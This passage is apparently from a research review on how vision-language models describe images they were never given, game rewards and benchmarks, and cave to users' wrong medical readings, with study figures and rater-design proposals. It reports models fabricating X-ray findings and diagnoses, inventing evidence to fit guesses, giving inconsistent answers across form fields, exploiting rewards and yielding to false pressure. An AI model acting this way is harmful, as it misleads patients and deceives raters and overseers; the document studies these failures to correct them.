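One apparent remedy is to penalise answers that don't depend on the image, though this can create new problems. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos and measured how often its answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. That share rose from about 0.75 to 0.91, mostly between training steps 16 and 24. Xu then penalised correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling. A penalty of 1 lowered the share to 0.67, and a penalty of 2 lowered it to 0.48. Starting the penalty before the sudden rise worked much better than starting it afterwards.

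Accuracy fell too, from 82% without the penalty to 61% and 55%. Xu interprets much of the drop as the loss of lucky guesses, but the reward could also explain it. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer earns nothing if the model gives the same answer when the frames are shuffled, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. Many questions about a video, such as the colour of a car, have the same answer in any order of frames, so the model could raise its reward by getting them wrong.

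Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, changed the questions instead of the reward. They first trained models on geometry problems with every image replaced by a plain grey rectangle. When tested with real images, a 3-billion-parameter model improved about half as much as it did when trained on real images, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved nearly four fifths as much. They then built questions that nobody could answer without looking at the image, such as where the lowest point on a plot lies horizontally. Each question came with two plots, which usually had different answers.

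Training on these plots raised the larger model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with grey rectangles produced almost none of this gain. Adding a caption that revealed the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds, even though the images were still included. LLaVA-RLHF avoided this problem by giving its captions to the reward model but not to the model being trained.

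The equivalent for human ratings would be to show a rater one description and two X-rays, only one of which has a blunted angle, and ask which X-ray it describes. The text would be the same for both, so a reward model couldn't use it to predict the choice. A rater who can't read X-rays would have to guess, which would add noise to the data rather than a preference for confident prose.

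## Findings described that are not in the image

Asking a model about an image without supplying one is a simple way to test whether its descriptions depend on images. A model that reads X-rays should reply that no image was supplied. Leading commercial models have often described an image anyway, in the detailed, confident style that untrained raters tend to favour. Rewarding confident descriptions could produce this behaviour, but so could other parts of training. The clearest experiment on the cause used no human ratings.

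### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude 200 questions about images without attaching any images. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, circuit diagrams, birds and licence plates. They used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. They counted a reply that did neither as a mirage, their word for describing an image that nobody supplied. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

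When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report under the usual headings, describing clear lungs, a normal heart and no pleural effusion. If a patient had tried to upload the X-ray and the upload had failed, that report would have been falsely reassuring. Gemini 3 Pro located a large stroke on a brain scan that didn't exist. When asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail. A pathologist without the slide would have no reason to prefer either description.

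The 60% figure is only a rough guide to ordinary use. The judge checked whether a reply admitted the image was missing, not whether it invented detail, so a reply that made no claim about an image could still count as a mirage. The researchers also sent their questions through the developer interface. In ordinary chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, unless the message mentioned an attachment.

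### Invented diseases

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind. They told it that the message had one attachment, but they included no image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease outnumbered them. These included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

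Asking a model for a diagnosis may itself prompt it to name a disease. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Images tend to be included in training collections because they show something noteworthy, so a model that answers as if it had seen the likeliest image for a question will often describe an abnormal one.

The disease a model names can also depend on the patient. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about missing X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs, varying the user's stated age, sex and race. Without those details, Claude never named a disease. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time, but when he asked about a "skin lesion", it always declined. GPT-5.4 named diseases for every group of patients, including sarcoidosis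 in 77% of replies to a 32-year-old Black man asking about a chest X-ray. Gemini rarely named a disease.

Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so Vohra can't tell whether the models had learned true disease rates or a bias. Either way, a rater will find it harder to doubt an invented diagnosis that fits the patient's demographics. Vohra also had the models fill in a form with separate fields for reasoning and diagnosis. In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in the reasoning field that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A rater who read only the reasoning would probably approve of Claude's caution, but hospital software using just the diagnosis field would record a suspected melanoma.

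### High scores without images

Developers usually measure a model's understanding of images with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visuals. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was generally higher on medical ones.

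These percentages include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, tossing a coin gives 50%, which is 71% of the score of a model that gets 70% right with images. The prompts for several benchmarks also required the models to pick an answer, so an honest refusal could only lose marks. The results in the table, calculated partly from the researchers' counts of correct answers, are for MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images. The last column gives accuracy with images after a cleaning procedure described below.

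| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Cleaned set, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 23.2% |

Random guessing would score 20%. Without images, GPT-5.1 keeps 57% of its advantage over chance, and Gemini 3 Pro keeps 25%. Asadi and colleagues write that every model's score without images was higher than the number of points it gained from having them. By their own figures, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Models can evidently answer many questions about micrographs without seeing them, but the number varies widely between models.

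### Guessing openly and cleaning the benchmarks

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction than when the researchers left the image out without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it scored higher without the instruction in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

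Asadi and colleagues conclude that when a model responds as if the image were there, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it guesses openly. They compared the two conditions only in GPT-5.1, and the instruction to guess may have changed how much effort the model put into each question. Either way, GPT-5.1 got more answers right when it responded as if it could see the image. A training reward that counted only right answers would therefore favour an invented description over an admission that the image was missing.

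The researchers' cleaning method, B-Clean, first gives the models being compared each question without its image and doesn't tell them the image is missing. It discards every question that any of the models gets right, then tests all of them on the remaining questions with the images restored. On MicroVQA, this left only 240 questions, and the models' accuracy on them was close to random guessing.

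Some of that fall comes from the method itself. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of questions, so B-Clean could discard nearly half of a benchmark in which every question needed the image. Any of the three models would then score zero on the remaining questions if it gave the same answers with the image as without it. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. The ranking of those models changed on two of the three cleaned benchmarks.

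### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

The most extreme result came from a model that can't process images. ReXVQA is a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues removed the X-rays and trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers. On held-out test questions, the model beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

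Unlike the model, the radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions beforehand, so the result mostly shows how predictable the answers were. But the model also learned to explain its answers by citing visual findings, none of which could have come from an X-ray. The researchers say its explanations were comparable to those supplied with the benchmark, and some were indistinguishable, but they describe no blind test with readers.

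A rater who sees only the text, or who can't read the X-ray, learns nothing about the patient from such an explanation that wasn't already in the question. Checking whether the explanation supports the answer doesn't help, because the model can invent findings to fit its guess. A radiologist could reject the false findings by looking at the X-ray, but even they couldn't tell a lucky guess from a correct reading.

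### Blank, wrong and damaged images

Giving a model no image is different from giving it an X-ray that it reads badly. Ahmed and colleagues came closer to the second case by giving ten openly available models either a black image or a real image that didn't match the question. An AI judge found that the models answered as if the image supported the question in 45–88% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the lowest overall rate, did so for 74% of black images, 24% of images from an unrelated field and 38% of wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A mix-up between two patients' X-rays would be especially hard to notice because the description would look like any other.

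The true rates are probably lower. When people labelled 420 replies without knowing the judge's verdicts, they confirmed only about 60% of the mirages it had reported. A version of the judge from *Mirage*, which reads only the reply, did worse, at 48%, partly because it counts a correct description of the wrong image as a mirage. The original test had no images, so this mistake couldn't arise there.

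In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model was asked where a large mass on a scan came from. It answered that the mass came from the pituitary gland, and gave the same sentence for a blank image and an unrelated one.

Damaged images are even closer to what a model faces with a poor scan. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical model, on degraded versions of medical images it had initially read correctly. At the level of visual noise the study treats as the breaking point, MedGemma still answered for 65% of retinal photographs instead of declining, and 38% of its replies were wrong answers. With blur, it answered for only 16%, and 9% of its replies were wrong answers. On photographs of skin lesions, it almost never declined under either kind of damage.

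In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour inside two open models that did have the right image. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and not mirage-like if the model declined to answer without it. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds apart. To limit differences in wording, they built the main training pairs from paraphrases of one question about one image.

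On radiology questions, these probes were right 72–81% of the time, compared with 59–62% for a classifier that used only the words of the reply. Probes that compared the model's activity with and without the image reached 97%. That result may be close to circular, because the activity without the image probably reflects the refusal or answer that determined the label.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes produces a mirage by answering from the wording of the question, and sometimes by forming something like a false image internally. Their evidence for the false images comes mainly from the radiology questions, where mirage-like replies were common even though the wording didn't make the right answer more likely. Removing predictable questions from the training data might reduce the first kind of mirage but probably wouldn't reduce the second. The researchers present the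 distinction as a hypothesis, because their probes can't show that a pattern of activity caused a reply.

### Rates in later models

OpenAI tests its models on questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the earlier model o3 replied deceptively 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning version did so 9% of the time. During training, OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting when it couldn't complete a task, including tasks with missing images.

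The improvement didn't last. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of such questions, and GPT-5.2 answered 54%. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 answered 89%. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the model following the required format instead of declining to answer.

The models in *Hearsay* are newer, and when the user gave no personal details, they named a disease in at most 19% of replies for any kind of image. That isn't clear evidence of progress since *Mirage*, because Vohra's form asked whether an image was present, which may have prompted the models to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related test with an unavailable search tool instead of a missing image. The preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra,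 but this improvement might not carry over to missing X-rays.

### Other possible causes

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training on images, questions and answers is enough to produce mirages, even without human ratings. This training raises the probability that the model gives the known answer. Write $V$ for the image, $Q$ for the question and $A$ for the answer, and let $H$ measure how uncertain the answer remains. The best possible model that uses the image has an average loss of $H(A \mid Q,V)$, and the best one that ignores it has an average loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is the information that the image adds:

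$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

Suppose a dataset often asks whether an X-ray shows an effusion, and the answer is always clear from the X-ray. If half the answers are "no", ignoring the X-rays adds 0.69 nats per question to a model's cross-entropy loss. If nine answers in ten are "no", it adds only 0.33, so the model has less incentive to learn to use the X-rays. The usual training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never penalises the model for answering when it should decline.

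An experiment that used no raters or reward model supports part of this argument. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions with the correct images and known answers. Its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. Its accuracy on valid images also rose, from 49% to 56%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

Some of the rise may come from learning to answer briefly and directly. Instructing the original model to give a direct answer raised its mirage rate from 45% to 90%, much as strict formats raised the rate in GPT-5.2. Adding training examples with blank and wrong images, where the correct response was to decline, cut the rate to 6%, but the model then also declined 22% of questions with valid images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left the mirage rate at 77%.

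The text-only chest X-ray model also learned to cite nonexistent findings without preference training. Predictable questions explain much of its accuracy and much of other models' scores without images. But they don't explain why different models described a missing slide as kidney or heart muscle, since nothing in the question suggested either.

Reinforcement learning may add to the problem. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI mentions deceptive text in pretraining data and rewards that teach models to "trick" fallible graders. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages are a form of reward hacking, but they haven't tested this. They mean a reward for correct answers, which a model could earn by guessing well even if no human rater saw its replies.

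### Before and after preference training

In comparisons on everyday photographs, models mostly make fewer unsupported claims after preference training than before it. This counts against raters' preferences being the main cause of such claims, although the comparisons use preferences meant to penalise hallucination. In *OViP* (2025), ordinary direct preference optimisation cut the share of descriptions that mention an absent object from 51% to 27% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. The descriptions also covered slightly fewer of the objects present (48.9%, down from 50.0%), and the model's accuracy on general visual tests fell.

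*Beyond Seeing* (2026) found a similar trade-off between reducing hallucinations and keeping descriptions complete, but no independent human reviewers had checked the preferences it used. The choice of training text also matters. In one example from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), hallucinations persisted after ordinary direct preference optimisation but nearly disappeared when the model first learned from corrected versions of its own answers.

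Human ratings had a weaker effect in LLaVA-RLHF, where the share of answers with a hallucination barely changed even though the raters could read the photographs. Preference training can therefore reduce unsupported claims or leave them roughly unchanged, depending on what the preferences reward. None of these comparisons used raters who couldn't read the images. The nearest evidence is still the shopping assistant, whose unsupported claims multiplied after training on simulated customers' immediate feedback.

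A developer could test the effect by asking the same model the 200 questions from *Mirage* just before and just after preference training. A model that already answers 96% of such questions has little room to get worse, so the developer would also need to count false findings on real X-rays.

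## Giving way to a user who misreads the image

Some false statements about an image start with the user. Suppose a patient uploads the chest X-ray and writes, "I think this is pneumonia. Do you agree?" One reply agrees, while the other says that the lungs look clear and that the blunted left corner may mean a small effusion. A rater who can't read the X-ray may prefer the reply that fits what they already believe. A patient rating the replies with a thumbs-up button may then favor the one that agrees. A paid rater with no view may adopt the patient's or find the agreeing reply more helpful. Training on such choices can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with what a user says or seems to want despite the evidence.

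Using raters who can read the image doesn't entirely remove the problem. Suppose patients who name a finding are right 70% of the time, and radiologists always choose the true reply. The agreeing reply then wins 70% of comparisons. A reward model that can't read X-rays can't separate the patients who are right from those who are wrong, so it learns to score agreement about 0.85 higher. A model that initially agreed half the time, trained on this reward with a penalty strength of 0.1, would end up agreeing almost always, including with the 30% of patients who are wrong.

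### What preference data reward

The evidence that real ratings favour agreement comes from text. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the worker chose. Truthful replies were more likely to be chosen, but matching the user's beliefs and preferences was also consistently among the best predictors of being chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

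In another of their experiments, crowdworkers could not look anything up, which is closer to rating an image they cannot read. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and showed the workers two replies to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that explained the mistake. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored agreement higher for 95% of all the misconceptions, which suggests that a short, plain description of an effusion could lose to a reply that agrees with the user's misreading.

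Claude 2 already showed sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning, and some forms increased during it. Using the same reward model to pick the best of several replies reduced two forms of sycophancy. One of these, repeating a user's mistake without correcting it, had increased during reinforcement learning.

Later work has weakened the simple claim that human feedback teaches flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how far replies endorsed a user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

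Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. Where users were wrong, the datasets differed. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn from a dataset full of valid claims to associate agreement with reward in general, as in the example of the patients who are right 70% of the time. They also found that, without any further training, placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

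### Wrong suggestions about medical images

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 vision-language models on 2,122 medical images, each with a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis. It then added a message that favoured a wrong option. The 90 prompts covered nine kinds of bias, three each for patients, medical students and physicians. A patient might cite a website, a student might cite a professor, and a physician might cite years of experience. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that match the user's wrong option.

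| Model | Type | Accuracy without bias | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | Medical | 32.8% | 98.8% |
| Qilin-Med-VL-Chat | Medical | 29.8% | 97.7% |
| RadFM | Medical | 23.8% | 77.2% |
| MedDr | Medical | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | General, open | 48.1% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General, commercial | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | General, commercial | 66.3% | 59.2% |

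The paper says that most medical models had rates above 95%, but in its results only two of the four did. The rate includes wrong answers that the model would have given anyway. On a question with four options, a model that is right a third of the time and spreads its errors evenly would match the user's wrong option about 22% of the time by chance. LLaVA-Med's 98.8% is far above that, but chance matches make smaller differences between models hard to interpret. The researchers also kept only prompts that had worked in preliminary trials, so ordinary users would probably mislead these models less often.

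Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are especially susceptible to authority. GPT-4.1's results don't fit that conclusion well, since it followed an overconfident physician 50.3% of the time and a patient citing online information 63.4% of the time.

Newer models vary just as widely. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on pathology images, clock faces, mathematical figures and photographs that invite stereotypes, using only questions that each model had first answered correctly. When the user included a wrong answer with the question, Gemini 3 Flash adopted it 17% of the time on average and Mistral Small 4 did so 60% of the time. Simply stating the wrong answer again worked more often than claiming authority (58% of the time versus 45%).

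### Do models that hallucinate less give way more?

Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, measured hallucination and sycophancy together in six open models with 7–8 billion parameters, using 1,151 questions about medical images. They challenged each correct answer in three separate conversations:

- The first challenge began "A senior radiologist disagrees with your assessment", gave a false answer and asked the model to reconsider.
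- The second reported that five board-certified radiologists had unanimously reached the false answer.
- The third attributed the false answer to the 2025 edition of the American College of Radiology's guidelines.

Their hallucination score, L-VASE, compares the model's behaviour on a slightly blurred image and a heavily blurred one. At each step in an answer, a model gives every possible next word or word piece a raw score, called a logit. With $\ell_{\text{weak}}$ for the logits under slight blur and $\ell_{\text{dist}}$ for those under heavy blur, the score is

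$$H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(1.5\,\ell_{\text{weak}} - 0.5\,\ell_{\text{dist}})\big)$$

averaged over the steps and over five sampled answers. The softmax turns logits into probabilities, and the entropy $H$ measures how widely those probabilities are spread. Subtracting the heavy-blur logits favours words that depend on visible detail. Aranya and Desai treat a low score as a sign of less hallucination, but it is an indirect sign, because a model can also settle firmly on a false finding.

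Their sycophancy score, CCS, weights each change of answer by the model's confidence $c_i$ in its original answer. For $N$ correctly answered questions and three challenges, it is

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{p=1}^{3} c_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ changes under challenge } p]$$

The table gives results for the 451 radiology questions from one dataset, VQA-RAD.

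| Model | Hallucination score | Challenges resisted | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.309 | 0% | 0.915 |
| MedGemma | 0.492 | 2.7% | 0.918 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.626 | 13.9% | 0.675 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.663 | 5.0% | 0.575 |
| IDEFICS2 | 0.711 | 30.3% | 0.554 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.944 | 0.6% | 0.751 |

The two models with the lowest hallucination scores gave way to the user almost every time. Aranya and Desai also compute a Clinical Safety Index, which is the geometric mean of the resistance rate, one minus the hallucination score, and one minus CCS. No model scored above 0.35 out of 1 on this index.

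Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the hallucination score and CCS was −0.53. This is statistically significant if the combinations are treated as independent, but they are not, because each model contributes three results. With one average per model, the correlation is −0.49, and random rankings of six models would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a third of the time.

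The two scores are also partly linked by how they are calculated, since a model that puts high probability on its words tends to get a low entropy and a high CCS. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL both gave way almost every time, yet their CCS values differ widely because Qwen3-VL was more confident. The plain resistance rate avoids this problem. Averaged over the three datasets, five of the models rank exactly as a trade-off would predict, but LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates most by this measure and almost never resists.

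Results from six small open models can't establish a general trade-off. Aranya and Desai suggest that stronger preference training may make models both more accurate and more obedient, but they didn't vary the training to test this. Model size may matter too. In tests on text health records, *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found larger models much more resistant to pressure than small ones, though even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave way.

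*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a given model defends an answer better when it has seen the image, which comparing models also can't show. The study gave a leading commercial-grade model 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, with either the real image or a white rectangle. When the user claimed that three specialists agreed on another answer, the model changed 94.4% of its answers with the image and 98.1% without it. When the user only asked whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% with the image and 51.8% without it.

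Seeing the image made little difference here, but the model may not have needed it. On 38 of the 60 questions, it consistently answered correctly with or without the image. Only four questions clearly required the image, and the model gave up its correct answer to each the first time it was challenged. A model from another company changed only about a third of its answers when faced with the claim of consensus.

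### When deferring is reasonable

A model that changes its answer because a senior radiologist disagrees may be doing the right thing. Suppose the model detects effusions correctly 70% of the time and the radiologist 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on whether there is an effusion, the probability that the radiologist is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 79\%$$

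The model should usually defer to a user who says a radiologist read the image differently, but it has only the user's word for this. If half of such claims are genuine and the rest are as likely to be wrong as right, the probability that the reported reading is correct falls to 50%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, it falls to about 21%, and the model should keep its answer. Someone who knows only that the model changed its answer can't tell whether it should have.

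In EchoBench and the six-model study, every suggestion from the user was false, so every concession counts as a failure. This fairly measures the harm a mistaken user can cause, but it is a poor test of a model's judgement. LLaVA-Med answered only a third of EchoBench's questions correctly, so following the user would improve its accuracy if ordinary users were right more often than that.

*BASIL* (2025) offers a stricter definition for text models. It asks a model for probabilities before and after it receives new information, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how far the first estimate should have moved. Any larger shift toward the user counts as excessive. The calculation starts from the model's own estimates, so a model can update consistently and still be badly wrong about the X-ray.

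Leading text models seem to weigh sources by credibility. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attached the same wrong answer to different sources and found that four models followed it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer more often adopted the source's than the user's. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. The researchers conclude that this kind of sycophancy comes from giving the user's assertion too much weight, and that describing it as a bid for approval puts too much emphasis on the user. Preference training could still be a cause, since raters' choices could have taught the models to give the assertion that weight.

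### Separating deference from other effects

Medical models may follow a sentence simply because it is in their context. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning about a radiology image, such as "left" to "right", and presented the altered text as coming from different sources. The table shows how often the model's answer changed.

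| Label on the same text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| A senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| A medical student's note | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| The model's own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |

MedGemma followed text attributed to a senior radiologist 3.6 points more often than text attributed to a student. LLaVA-Med showed no significant difference between the two, and neither model followed the radiologist's text more often than text labelled only "Evidence". Claimed seniority therefore explains little of their behaviour. An instruction to trust the text had a larger effect on MedGemma, raising the rate at which it followed the text from 46.9% to 55.9%. When the image was also replaced with a grey rectangle, the rate rose to 68.3%. It is sensible to rely more on a note when there is no image to contradict it, so not all of this is sycophancy.

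In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user dispute models' answers to yes-or-no radiology questions for up to ten turns, sometimes attaching a crude fake prescription. Four small open models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers. The prescription raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.9% to 89.6% under one script, but lowered it for Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9% under another. In 40% of the conversations where a model rejected the prescription and kept its correct answer, it later abandoned that answer anyway.

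On a yes-or-no question, a model that changes its answer for any reason ends up agreeing with the user who challenged it. In a control in the same study, when a model's first answer was wrong, the scripted user argued for that same wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B still switched to the correct answer in 47% of conversations without the prescription and 70% with it. Some of its apparent concessions in the main test may therefore have been changes that the user's argument didn't cause.

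To distinguish deference from sycophancy, a test needs challengers who are sometimes right, so that a model loses marks both for always yielding and for never yielding. It should keep the claim fixed while varying the source's reliability, and include a plain "are you sure?" to measure how often the model changes its answer when given no reason to. With more than two answer options, the test would also separate agreeing with the user from just changing the answer.

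The challenge should also include a claim that can be checked against the image. If a user says that both costophrenic angles are sharp when one is blunted, a model that can see the blunting has a reason to disagree, even with a radiologist. Felizzi and colleagues propose such a test, in which a model that uses the image should reject a false visual claim only when it has the real image.

### Filtering out the pressure

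Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, tried to remove social pressure before the model answers. Their prompt, VIPER, has the model first write a summary of only the visual findings, medical facts and measurements, leaving out criticism, emotional appeals and claims of consensus. The model then answers as a medical expert and must cite the findings. The original message stays in the model's input, so the method depends on the summary influencing the answer more than the message does.

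The researchers tested 16 models on questions where pressure had already made models change correct answers. VIPER prevented 40.6% of these failures on average, and 94.7% for its best model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning prevented 24.5%. Telling the model to act as a confident expert prevented about 36%, so the filter added only about five points. VIPER did worse than the expert prompt for two of the four medical models, and it prevented only 20.3% of failures when the pressure came as an expert's correction. A model influenced by the user can write a biased summary, and the filter then does not remove the error.

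VIPER's benchmark had no cases in which the user was right, so it didn't test whether the filter also blocks good corrections. In text models, reducing how often a model gives way to users tends to reduce how often it accepts good corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often models adopted an answer from the user and from a source described as reliable, with half the suggestions correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the reliable source only 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98%. Prompts warning against sycophancy lowered both rates. A hospital that chose a model only for its resistance to users could end up with one that also ignores its radiologists.

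Developers could instead change the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement when users need correcting. Shapira and colleagues analyze how preference training amplifies sycophancy and derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop endorsement of false beliefs from becoming more common. Both remedies depend on knowing which users are wrong, and recognizing that a user has misread an X-ray takes someone who can read it.

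## Expert raters, panels and written corrections

Hiring more lay raters doesn't add anyone who can read the X-ray. In the earlier calculation, each lay rater picked the false pneumonia description with probability 0.56. If 101 of them vote independently, the majority is wrong about 89% of the time, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to favor the description that each rater slightly prefers. A developer has to use different raters or ask for something other than a quick choice.

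### Sending images to people who can read them

The obvious change is to send each image to someone trained to read that kind, for example a chest X-ray to a radiologist, a tissue slide to a pathologist, or a wiring diagram to an electrical engineer. The choice of rater must depend on the question as well as the image. A photograph of a mole may look like an everyday picture, but it needs a trained rater if the user asks whether the mole is cancer.

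A medical degree alone is not enough to qualify someone to rate X-ray descriptions, since the radiologists in Gaube's study separated right advice from wrong far better than other physicians did. The case for matching raters to their specialty is weaker for text. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. Judging a case in their own apparent specialty made no detectable difference to how often physicians disagreed. This is a weak test, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded. Reading an image also probably depends more on specialised practice than judging a general health answer does.

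Routing will sometimes fail, so raters also need a "cannot judge" button. The lay raters in the earlier calculation notice the false description 30% of the time and otherwise choose the confident one 80% of the time. If half of those who notice nothing press the button, then of every 100 raters, 30 notice the error and choose correctly, 35 abstain and 35 choose by tone, 28 of them for the false description. The false description then wins 28 of 65 votes, or 43%. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the optimal model would write it about 1.5% of the time instead of 74%. The two descriptions would tie if only 29% of the raters who notice nothing abstained.

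That large gain from one button depends on people knowing what they can't judge. A confident-sounding description may discourage them from pressing the button, and paying them only for completed choices will too. AI raters may not help either, since *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that AI evaluators of medical answers seldom abstained.

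The form should separate "I can't read this image" from "this claim can't be checked from this image". If a rater can't read an image, the developer can send it to someone else, but no rater can confirm from a single X-ray that an effusion is new. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark of suggested edits to CT reports, leaves out every edit that refers to an earlier scan for this reason. A developer could also leave out such claims, or count them as errors because the image doesn't support them.

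### Reading the image before the description

Even a specialist who sees the description first may look for features that fit it. The evidence on whether experience protects against this is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI suggestions. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. This is weak evidence that experience makes a rater immune, because each experience group had only 30 such readings. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions cut very experienced readers' accuracy from 82% to 46%.

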